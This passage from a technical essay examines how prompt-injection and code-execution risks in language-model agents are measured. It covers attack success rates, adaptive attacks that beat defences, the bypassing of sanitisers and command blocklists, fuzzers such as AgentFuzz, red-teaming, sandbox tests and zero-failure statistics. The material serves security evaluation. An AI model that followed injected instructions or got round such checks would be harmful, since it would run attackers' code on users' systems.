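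Keeping a defence secret gave only limited protection. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls both times. The search program beat MELON 76% of the time without being told how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the design. The program could find most of the weaknesses using only feedback from repeated attempts.

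A success rate above 90% indicates what a determined attacker can eventually achieve, not how many real attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence. Against some filters, the search program also received the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. They did not study how difficult each defence was to break.

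### Success rates for a stated attacker

Measurement is arguably still useful when attackers adapt. Safes are rated by how many minutes they resist a specified set of tools, although nobody knows how often burglars will come. A tester can likewise fix the attacker's knowledge, methods and number of attempts, and count the successes. This gives a conditional probability of success, and developers have started to publish such figures.

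The Opus 5 system card includes results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which built it with government institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios in which hidden instructions try to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or taking over a system. The 1,130 attacks came from a competition, and the organisers kept those that worked on many models. Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. The last column applies the repeated-trials formula to the rounded single-attempt rate:

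| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The measured figures are lower than they would be if attempts were independent, probably because nearly every attack fails in some scenarios while attacks succeed easily in others. The gap widens with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula gives 38% after ten and 99% after 100, so testers need to measure the rate for 100 attempts rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

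Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards but tested competitors' models through public services that may have had some, so the comparison is not exact. The benchmark also used a fixed set of attacks, which makes it a weaker test of attackers who adapt. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports more recent results from Gray Swan's own tracker, ranging from 2.3% within 15 attacks for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so the choice of model can change the rate by a factor of about 40.

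Anthropic tested coding agents with an automated attacker called Shade, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded (about 45 of 8,000), and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A safeguard that checks tool results for hidden instructions lowered the success rate to 0.18% and the number of scenarios with a successful attack to four.

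In a similar test of agents that operate a computer's screen, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%). All of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, which puts the success rate there at about 7.5%. An attacker who could choose the task would choose that scenario.

The success rate also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment. For an agent operating a screen, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. If this test also had 14 scenarios, 78.6% and 57.1% correspond to 11 and 8 of them. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 14 is roughly 49% to 95%, too wide to justify reporting the rate to a decimal place.

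Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive. The attacker practises on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. However, Shade's coding attacks were developed against earlier models, and an attacker who practised on Opus 5 might do better. Attempts can also take little effort, because a single set of hidden instructions on a public page reaches every agent that reads the page.

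The competition that preceded the benchmark gives the best evidence on whether a success rate stays stable while people try to raise it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the rate stayed fairly constant over the competition. This supports the view that a success rate can be measured for a stated group of attackers.

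The rate is still an average over good and bad attempts, and attackers can reuse the good ones. The researchers reran a selection of successful attacks. Those that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. On the Claude and GPT models, successful attacks worked again on the same model at least half the time. A rate of 0.5% can therefore help estimate how long finding a successful attack may take, but it is a poor guide to what happens once someone has found one.

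The attempts were also not independent, because attacks were reused. The researchers removed exact copies, but 63 successful attacks were minor variations on one template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Their 95% confidence interval for coding scenarios, 2.41% to 2.62%, is therefore probably too narrow. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may conceal repeats of the same attack, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

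These rates understate the risk for code execution, because an attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent performed the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Code can do damage whether or not the user finds out, so the more relevant rate is how often the agent performed the action at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official success rate.

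Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attacker, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. This is plausible for a typical attacker, who knows less. For the strongest attacker, who could copy the best attack from the competition and improve it, the measured rate is closer to a lower bound. The reply to the adaptive-attacker argument therefore works for a specified attacker, but we can't convert a success rate into a frequency of arbitrary code execution in deployment without also knowing how many attacks a product will face and how good they could be.

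Published attack success rates are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how often real attackers will succeed. In an earlier test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, and new safeguards reduced the share of attacks on Opus 4.5 that succeeded from 8.0% to 1.4%. That reduction is informative provided that the attacker had a fair chance to adapt to the new safeguards.

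### Attacks that low rates did not predict

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* responded to a result in the same system card. No attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, when a set of safeguards called auto mode was on. Auto mode checks incoming text and uses a classifier to block dangerous tool calls.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic approval setting with the same name. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of that setting which Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample. Both results can be correct, because the firm measured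 its own 72 scenarios and Rehberger looked for a case outside them.

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* (Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov, July 2026) demonstrated arbitrary code execution through two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When a user asked either agent to review an untrusted software library for security, an attacker's program ran on the machine hosting the agent. Both agents were in modes that approve many commands automatically. The attack did not include a sandbox escape.

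Khlaaf and Milanov developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They repeated it "numerous times, with success" but gave no success rate. The demonstration proves that the path existed in the versions they tested, but doesn't show how often attackers use it. It is still a useful check on the published rates. In Anthropic's coding test, Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate of the four Claude models, at 0.31% of attempts with extended thinking, yet this purpose-built attack worked on it repeatedly.

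The AI Now Institute concludes that changes to the model cannot remove the problem, and advises against letting any agent read untrusted data if it can also execute arbitrary code. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI accepts that better training will not fix the weakness, but disputes the conclusion that AI is unsuitable for defensive security work. He blames a particular design, in which one process handles untrusted data, can run commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection.

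Under either position, if outsiders can write to the pages the assistant reads, the owner should assume that one of them can eventually get the model to write the program they want. Protection in branch A of the attack tree then has to come from controlling which pages the assistant reads or limiting what the sandbox allows the program to do.

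## Testing methods that look for execution paths

The attack tree for the assistant assumed that the inference engine's parser has a flaw. An engineer has to test the product to find out whether it does. The main methods are static taint analysis, which traces data through source code; fuzzing, which runs the product on many generated inputs; red-teaming, in which people or models play the attacker; and fixed test suites. Any of them can reveal a path to code execution, but they differ in what an engineer can conclude when they find nothing.

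### Static taint analysis

Static taint analysis examines a program without running it. An engineer lists the sources, which are the places where data that outsiders may influence enters the program, and the sinks. A tool then marks everything that comes from a source as tainted, follows the mark through the code, and reports any path on which a tainted value arrives at a sink. In the calculator that runs model-written Python, the path is short:

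1. The program calls the model and stores the reply, which is now tainted.
2. It cuts the code out of the reply and stores it under a new name, which is tainted too.
3. It passes that value to exec, and the tool reports a path.

If the program rejected everything except numbers and arithmetic operators before step 3, the tool should remove the mark, because the check makes the value harmless. Programmers call such a check a sanitiser.

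*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMSmith, an early tool for products built on language models. It looks for chains of function calls that lead from a function app developers use to a dangerous one. For example, one chain in LangChain starts at a function that creates an agent for answering questions about tables and ends at `exec`. LLMSmith extracted 51 chains from 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, with a false positive rate of 13.7%. The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities this way, 19 of which allowed remote code execution.

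A call chain shows that one function calls another, but not that the model's output passes between them. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that tracks the output. It starts from 97 functions known to return a model's output, and a language model reads the surrounding code to find wrappers that developers have written around them. The tool traces forwards from these sources and backwards from 236 sinks to find paths where the traces meet. The language model then discards paths where a sanitiser makes the output safe or outsiders can't influence the prompt.

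On 4,772 popular repositories, TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 projects, 74 of them for code or command injection. Developers received 40 of these reports and confirmed seven as flaws. The other 33 may include false alarms, reports that nobody answered and behaviour that the developers accept. In a separate breakdown of the tool's stages, tracing alone gave 95 real paths and 168 false ones, and the discarding stage reduced these to 78 and 36. About two thirds of the remaining reports were therefore correct, but the published counts do not fully agree. The fall from 95 to 78 implies that the tool discarded 17 real paths, whereas the paper lists four.

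Some false alarms came from calls that start a program without a shell, which are often safe, and others came from checks that the program makes only while running. People also find it difficult to judge a sanitiser. AnyNode, an extension for the image-generation program ComfyUI, ran model-written Python after rejecting any program that used a function on a list of forbidden ones. The list included the usual function for opening files but not a less common one that does the same job, so He and colleagues could get the model to write a program that passed the check and created a file. The coding tool gpt-engineer checked that every file path began with its own working folder, but the model could supply a path that began there and then used "..", which means the folder above, to leave it.

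Static analysis misses paths that the code assembles only at run time, such as when a program chooses a function by a name it has just read. It also misses paths that start from a source nobody listed. In the vLLM flaw, the parser received the model's tokens inside the inference engine, not from one of the functions that applications call to reach a model. A tool with a list like TaintP2X's would probably have missed the flaw unless someone had added the engine's own output as a source. A clean report means that the tool found no path it could follow between its listed sources and sinks.

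### The gap at the model call

A path that begins with an attacker's web page passes through the model, and source code does not show what the model does with the page. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, note that two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, stop tracing the path at this point because they don't treat the model's reply as a source of untrusted data.

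The cautious fix is to assume that everything in the prompt can influence everything in the reply. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption on 353 pairs of a prompt input and a sink in the same program. An analysis based on it caught every pair in which an attacker who controlled the input could influence what reached the sink, but only 31.2% of its alarms were correct. Their own method, PRISM, first classifies how the model used each input, for example by copying, summarising or ignoring it. With the best of four models doing the remaining code analysis, PRISM caught 93.6% of the real pairs, and 72.5% of its alarms were correct. Inputs that shaped generated code could reach the sink in 85% of their pairs, and inputs that the model only summarised could do so in none of their 11 pairs.

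PRISM is useful for deciding which alarms to read first, but using it to dismiss alarms is riskier. Its classifications come from running each prompt with an ordinary value, while an attacker would look for a value that the model does not ignore. For a sink as dangerous as exec, checking every alarm is probably worth the extra work, even though some will be false.

### Why a sink outlasts a refusal

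Xu and colleagues also reviewed the closed reports of prompt injection in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and tried to reproduce each attack with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six still worked. They attribute the failure of the others to the models' safety training. In one of the six, the attacker's message contains a command that prints the computer's file of password hashes, and OpenClaw runs the command if the model turns the message into a tool call.

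The models' refusals do not remove the flaws. The affected versions of OpenClaw still contain the path from model output to command, so an old attack could work again if an operator switches to a model that refuses less often. It might also work on the same model if an attacker rewords the message. A correct repair to the code closes the path for every model and every wording.

A sink with no effective check in front of it stays that way until someone changes the code, but a model that refuses a prompt once may comply the next time, because its replies are sampled. If a prompt makes a model write a dangerous tool call 5% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times will see only harmless replies about 60% of the time. Repeating the test can put an upper bound on the rate, but only for that prompt, model and settings.

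Testing the code separately also saves effort. An engineer can replace the model with a stub, a small program that returns whatever text the engineer chooses, and observe how the rest of the product handles hostile output. Ma and colleagues' replays of fixed attack texts worked the same way. Such a test does not measure P(D | I), the chance that the model produces the dangerous output.

### Fuzzing

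A fuzzer generates inputs, runs the program on each one and checks for behaviour that should never occur. It usually starts with a few valid inputs, called seeds, and alters them. The oracle is the test that decides whether a run produced forbidden behaviour. A simple oracle detects crashes, while one for arbitrary code execution might check whether a harmless marker command has run. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reached, and more often alter the inputs that got furthest.

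A fuzzer can test an inference engine's parser without running the model, by supplying text in the format of a tool call. This is fast because parsing a short text takes far less computing than generating it. The fuzzer can still miss a flaw if it varies only the parameters' values. The vLLM parser called eval only when a parameter had an undefined or unrecognised type, so a fuzzer that always declared standard types would never have reached the flaw.

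Fuzzing a whole product is harder because the input is ordinary language. Flipping random bits in an English sentence produces nonsense, which is unlikely to make a model call a particular tool. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, built AgentFuzz to deal with this. It works backwards from each sink to find the functions that lead there, and a language model uses their names to write a prompt that should trigger them. AgentFuzz then runs the agent, records which functions it called, and gives the prompt a score:

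F = αS + βD − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the ones that lead to the sink. D equals 1/xᵏ, where x is the shortest distance to the sink from any function that ran and k is a chosen constant, so D rises as the run gets nearer to the sink. P is a penalty that grows each time the fuzzer selects the same prompt or call chain, so that it doesn't keep working on the same one. The constants α and β set the weights of S and D. AgentFuzz alters the prompts with the highest scores.

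One of the flaws AgentFuzz found was in a popular agent with several search tools. Only the tool that checked permissions called eval. If the search text included the phrase "source_doc", eval ran whatever followed a colon in that text. In the paper's example, a prompt that asks for a search for the word "Agent" starts the ordinary search tool. Rewording the prompt to ask for a search with a permission check starts the vulnerable tool, but the search text still lacks "source_doc". AgentFuzz analyzes the code to determine which text would meet the condition, finds the part of the prompt that supplied the old search text, and replaces it with "source_doc:print(1)". The agent then runs print(1), a harmless command, which proves that the path exists.

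AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the 20 widely used open-source agents it was tested on, and the researchers confirmed that all 34 were exploitable. They report a precision 33 times that of LLMSmith, which implies that only about 3% of LLMSmith's reports were correct. LLMSmith's own team reported a false positive rate of 13.7%, but the two teams seem to have counted different things. A call chain can be correct, meaning that its functions do call one another, without giving an attacker a way to exploit the application.

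The cost of this precision is that the fuzzer has to run the product. He and colleagues tried LLMSmith, AgentFuzz and TaintP2X on 35 known flaws:

| Tool | Flaws it could analyse | Flaws it found |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 22 | 17 |
| AgentFuzz | 12 | 7 |
| TaintP2X | 35 | 27 |

AgentFuzz could not analyse the other 23, for reasons such as unsupported frameworks, but it found two flaws that TaintP2X missed. LLMSmith found another two. Together, the tools found 31 of the 35, so an engineer who is able to run more than one has reason to do so. The comparison is not neutral, because some of the 35 flaws came from the papers on LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, and all of them were already known.

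A fuzzer also finds only the flaws its oracle can detect. A later paper, *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, describes a similar fuzzer that looks for prompts that make an agent use up its computer's resources. It found 36 unknown flaws in 16 of 20 agents. An oracle that checks only for injected code would not be designed to detect them. Park and Yun (2026) explain in *Agentic Fuzzing* that fuzzers struggle with logic bugs, where the program does the wrong thing without behaving unusually, so there is no clear signal to detect. An agent that deletes a folder because of an instruction on a web page is a similar case. Park and Yun instead give an agent a past bug. The agent works out the cause, suggests where else the same mistake might occur and tests each suggestion.

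A fuzzer finding nothing means only that none of the inputs it tried produced a violation its oracle could detect. When the tests use a live model, the same inputs may produce one on another attempt.

### Estimating what fuzzing has not reached

Researchers can estimate how much a fuzzer has left undiscovered from how often it still finds something new, using a method borrowed from ecologists who study species. If an ecologist has caught many animals and several species have turned up only once, the next animal may well belong to a species not yet caught. This is unlikely if every species has turned up dozens of times.

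The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, expresses this as a formula. Suppose a fuzzer has run n inputs and sorted the results into behaviours, for instance by which functions ran. If f₁ is the number of behaviours it has seen exactly once, then

P(the next input shows an unseen behaviour) ≈ f₁ / n

With one million inputs and 20 behaviours seen once, the estimate is 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

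Any one of the million inputs could have come last. Its behaviour would then have been new only if none of the other 999,999 inputs had shown it. This is true of exactly 20 inputs, the ones that produced the behaviours seen once, so the share of inputs that would have revealed something new by coming last is 20 in a million.

Xu and colleagues used the estimate to check whether their 25 categories covered everything models do with an input. Across 1,140 program files, only one category appeared in exactly one file, so the estimated chance that the next file needs a new category is 1/1,140, or about 0.09%. The estimate is fragile when f₁ is this small. If that category had appeared in a second file, the estimate would have been zero, even though the next file could still have needed a new category.

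The estimate assumes that the tested inputs and future inputs are all independent draws from the same distribution. A fuzzer like AgentFuzz violates this assumption during the test, because it creates each prompt by altering an earlier one and steers towards the sinks. Users' prompts come from yet another distribution, and an attacker can search for the rare input that leads to execution. The figure of one in 50,000 would not describe the risk from someone who had planted a trigger phrase in the model.

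The estimate also depends on what counts as a behaviour. If the engineer treats every distinct reply as a separate behaviour, nearly all of them will occur once and the estimate will be close to 1. The estimate will be zero if the engineer records only which of five tools the agent called, because each will have been called thousands of times. A useful definition counts arbitrary code execution as a separate behaviour. If it hasn't occurred, the estimated 0.00002 includes its probability and that of every harmless behaviour the fuzzer hasn't yet triggered. The figure is therefore a rough upper limit on the probability of arbitrary code execution, but not a very reassuring one, since it would allow about 20 executions in a million calls.

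### Red-teaming by people and models

A red team plays the attacker under agreed rules, in which the owner states what the team may access and what would count as success. The team tries an attack, studies the response, revises the attack and reports the steps that worked so that the developers can repeat them. People can combine weaknesses in several components and recognise a violation that no oracle describes. Researchers at the AI Now Institute used this method to get two coding agents to run an attacker's program.

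*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) reported an early systematic test. Without access to the source code, the researchers tried a structured set of injections on 36 real applications and found 31 susceptible, though not necessarily to running an attacker's code. Liu, Deng and colleagues tested LLMSmith's attack method on 51 applications chosen as potentially open to code execution, and succeeded against 17, one of them by database injection. They had to check that code had actually run, because a model can produce a convincing result for code that was never executed. The other 34 applications were not necessarily safe, because the obstacles the researchers list include random replies, filters, process isolation and blocked network access, and a more patient attacker may get past some of these.

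Red teams should attack the product itself where possible. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, found real applications more vulnerable to prompt injection than the ones researchers use in experiments. They also found that simple attack instructions worked better than complex ones, so a team that tries only complex attacks may miss simple ones that work.

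Hacking contests are a form of red-teaming that offers prize money. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, which added a category for coding agents with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. Entrants had to attack through something they controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, during ordinary use of the agent. The rules excluded jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary and attacks that needed an unsafe or permission-less mode. Entrants demonstrated flaws in all three agents, including one in Codex that earned $40,000.

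Several entries against Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendor already knew about. Such overlaps are mildly encouraging, because if independent testers keep finding the same flaws, fewer easy ones probably remain. But they could also mean the testers use similar methods and share blind spots.

A language model can do some of this work when a program can automatically check whether its attempts succeed. Rashidi summarises a study of ShellSieve, in which a model proposes ways around a list of forbidden shell commands and the program runs each proposal in a sandbox to see whether it works. The researchers collected 1,709 of these lists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. AnyNode's list of forbidden Python functions could also be bypassed.

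When a red team finds nothing, the result shows only that this team found no attack with the skills, time and access it had. An outside firm's attacks on Claude Code's automatic approval setting had a success rate of 0.00%, but Rehberger found an attack that usually worked. A report of a failed attempt is therefore much more informative if it states who tried, for how long and what they knew about the system.

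### Fixed test suites

A fixed test suite is a list of cases with a rule for scoring each one. Because every system faces the same cases, an engineer can compare two models or check whether an update has made a product worse. However, the suite does not adapt, and a developer can improve the score by training a model on similar cases without making the model safer against new ones.

The RedCode test suite checks whether coding agents will execute or write code already known to be risky. According to Rashidi, it has more than 4,000 cases in Python and Bash, and its developers tried it on 19 models. The agents were more likely to reject risky actions on the operating system than subtly buggy code. A plausible reason is that a command to delete system files looks dangerous by itself, whereas spotting a subtle bug requires working out what the program does.

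A high score on RedCode is evidence about P(D | I) for the cases in that suite. The percentage of cases an agent rejects does not estimate how often it will run harmful code in use, because each rejection is one sample from the model and the suite's mix of risks may not match that of any product.

SandboxEval tests the environment instead of the model. Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, wrote 51 small Python programs by hand, each of which attempts something that malicious code might try on a Linux system. An engineer runs them in the place where the model's code would run and sees which ones succeed:

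| What the programs attempt | Tests |
|---|---|
| Read information about the system, its folders and its files | 19 |
| Create, change or delete files, or alter permissions | 17 |
| Contact the outside world, for example by web request or email | 8 |
| Cause damage, for example by filling the disk or shutting the system down | 7 |

No model takes part in this test, so refusals cannot hide a weakness. If the test program can make a web request, any other code in that sandbox probably can too. The owner has to decide which successes matter. Reading the time zone is usually harmless, and a data-analysis tool needs to create files. But reading environment variables, the settings that a system passes to its programs, may expose passwords.

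Rabin and colleagues tried the suite on one installation of Dyff, a system for evaluating AI models that runs the code they write. The tests largely confirmed that the installation was ready for untrusted code. They also showed that programs running inside it could read environment variables that needed further investigation, so the team reviewed the configuration. The test checked what the settings did in practice, though reading the configuration files might have revealed the same problem.

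A blocked action is stronger evidence than a model's refusal, because the sandbox will normally block the same action again until someone changes its configuration or software. But it shows only that one way of attempting the action fails. The programs in SandboxEval use ordinary commands and functions, and none tries to exploit an unknown flaw in the operating system's kernel, the core program that enforces most sandbox rules. A sandbox could therefore pass every relevant test and still fail to contain code designed to escape from it.

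## What a failure-free test record proves

Suppose an engineer sends 10,000 typical requests to a product built on a language model, and a reliable check for arbitrary code execution never raises an alarm. The engineer wants to know what this record implies about the rate of arbitrary code execution per call. A sceptic might answer that it implies nothing, because the probability is unknowable for this kind of system.

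### The argument that the probability is unknowable

The sceptic's three premises are broadly true, but they don't imply that any figure for the probability would be a guess. The first is that models are opaque, so nobody can predict their output from their internal numbers. The second is that models sample their output at random, so an input that is harmless today may not be harmless tomorrow. The third is that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all.

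Randomness in a model's output makes estimation easier, because a tester can get the repeated trials that statistical methods need by sending the same prompt many times. If a prompt leads to a dangerous output 5% of the time, 1,000 repetitions will produce about 50 such outputs, and the estimate will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of the truth. Repeating an input to a deterministic program normally gives the same result each time, but engineers still use probabilities for such programs. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains that a fault in a deterministic program causes a failure whenever a triggering input arrives, but nobody knows when the next one will arrive.

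A tester can count outcomes without understanding how the model produces them. NWQuantum's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes a method that arranges possible queries in a graph, draws conversations from it at random and estimates the probability of harm. The method needs the model's replies, but not an explanation of them. However, the model's opacity removes a reason to extend the result to other inputs. An engineer can read the code of an evaluator that accepts only numbers and arithmetic operators and draw a conclusion about every possible input, but nobody can currently read a large model in that way.

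Ordinary software cannot be tested exhaustively either. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years. Testing a random sample can still bound the failure rate, and the sample size needed depends on how low a rate the tester wants to demonstrate, not on the number of possible inputs. Littlewood describes the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency, which has about 100,000 lines of code. Experts could not test it on every input, but they agreed that the evidence supported a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands.

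Four specific problems limit what a failure-free test record can prove. Detecting very rare failures requires an enormous sample, the inputs in use may differ from the tested ones, trials may depend on one another, and the product may change after the test.

### The bound from zero failures

As in the repeated-trials formula, the chance that n independent calls all pass without an event is (1 − p)^n. A high rate would make a clean record unlikely. The tester therefore looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

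(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

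For the engineer's 10,000 clean calls, the upper bound on the rate is 3 in 10,000. The expected number of events in use is the rate times the number of calls, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same calculation to safety failures in general. At ten million calls a day, the test record is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to 3,000 events a day.

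By the same formula, a stricter bound of one event a day at this volume requires 30 million clean calls. A bound of one event a year requires about 11 billion, which is three years of the product's traffic.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on how plausible different rates were before the test. A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces 0.05 with 0.01, which raises the bound to 4.6/n. This gives Littlewood's figures for safety systems, which are about 4,600 clean demands for a claim of one failure in 1,000 and 46,000 for one in 10,000.

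Failure-free test records are also a poor way to rank products. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a model with a version trained further on secure examples. Two thousand runs of each typically produce no failures, so both get the same upper bound of 0.15% on their failure rate, and there is no way to tell from these runs whether the training helped.

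If the test does produce some events, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934. The 95% upper bound is the highest rate at which the chance of seeing so few events is still at least 5%. For small rates it works out as follows:

| Events in the test | 95% upper bound | After 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 in 10,000 |
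| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8 in 10,000 |

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a short proof that the method works for any true rate. The chance of seeing so few events falls as the true rate rises. The true rate can therefore exceed the bound only when the test produces an unusually low count, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Clopper-Pearson intervals can also have a lower end. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found three safety failures in 90 cases from Claude. The observed rate is 3.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.69% to 9.43%, so the true rate could plausibly be about a fifth of the observed one or nearly three times as high.

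All these bounds assume that the check detects every event. If it detects only half of them, the upper bound on the true rate doubles.

### How rare an event testing can rule out

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish that software meets the most demanding reliability requirements. They considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Seeing a single failure would therefore take, on average, over a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

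Such testing is more feasible for many products built on language models, because a tester can run calls in parallel and much faster than users make them. Butler and Finelli acknowledge this exception. If a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 16 days. The main limit is then money. At a hypothetical one cent per call, 30 million calls would cost $300,000 and 11 billion would cost $110 million. A large developer could afford to test for a rate of one event a day, but probably not one a year. If each test is a whole agent task costing a dollar, even the smaller test would cost $30 million.

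Repairing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli made this projection for a program whose failure probability had fallen from 98% per input to less than 0.1% after a handful of repairs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years. Data that Littlewood cites on large IBM systems help to explain the slow progress. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear once in 5,000 years of use. Testing removes the frequent faults early and leaves many rare ones, which an attacker may be able to trigger on purpose.

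Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in 1993 by asking how long a system with a clean record would continue without failing. They found that a system that has run for a given time without failure has only a 50% chance of running for the same time again. One way to derive this is to treat all failure rates as equally plausible before the test. After n clean calls, the chance that the next m are also clean is then

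(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If we assume before testing that every failure rate is equally likely, then after 10,000 clean calls there is a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean, and about a 0.1% chance that a day of ten million calls will be. The second figure is probably too pessimistic for most products, because the assumption gives a failure rate between 50% and 51% the same weight as one between 0% and 1%.

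A clean record also does little to distinguish between two low failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with the likelihood ratio, the chance of the result under one hypothesis divided by its chance under another. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 would pass them all 59% of the time, and one that fails on 1 in 2,000 would do so 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.77, so passing only slightly lowers the odds that the model has the higher failure rate. For rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, passing divides those odds by about 14.

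Kaur shows that for any failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, a run of 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot even halve the odds of that rate against a rate half as large. This is partly because the two rates being compared are so close. The same run still makes a rate of 1 in 10,000 very unlikely, because a system with that rate would pass less than 0.01% of the time.

As a remedy, Kaur proposes a test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. Ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match this, if unsafe systems fail on 1 in 1,000 prompts and safe ones on 1 in 2,000. Both the 90% and the 10% are hard to know. An engineer could estimate the 90% by planting known flaws in copies of the product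 and recording how often the red team finds them, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

### Where the test and the deployment differ

A bound on the failure probability applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Littlewood notes that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Even the extensive tests at Sizewell did not match the pattern of real demands, so they could not support a direct claim about reliability.

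A small mismatch between the test and real traffic can greatly raise the upper bound. If 1% of a product's calls are of a kind the test left out, such as calls in a language nobody tried, the test gives no information about the rate on those calls. The upper bound for the whole product then rises from 0.03% to just over 1%, or up to about 100,000 events a day at ten million calls a day. A bound from ordinary traffic gives almost no assurance against an attacker who searches for inputs that work.

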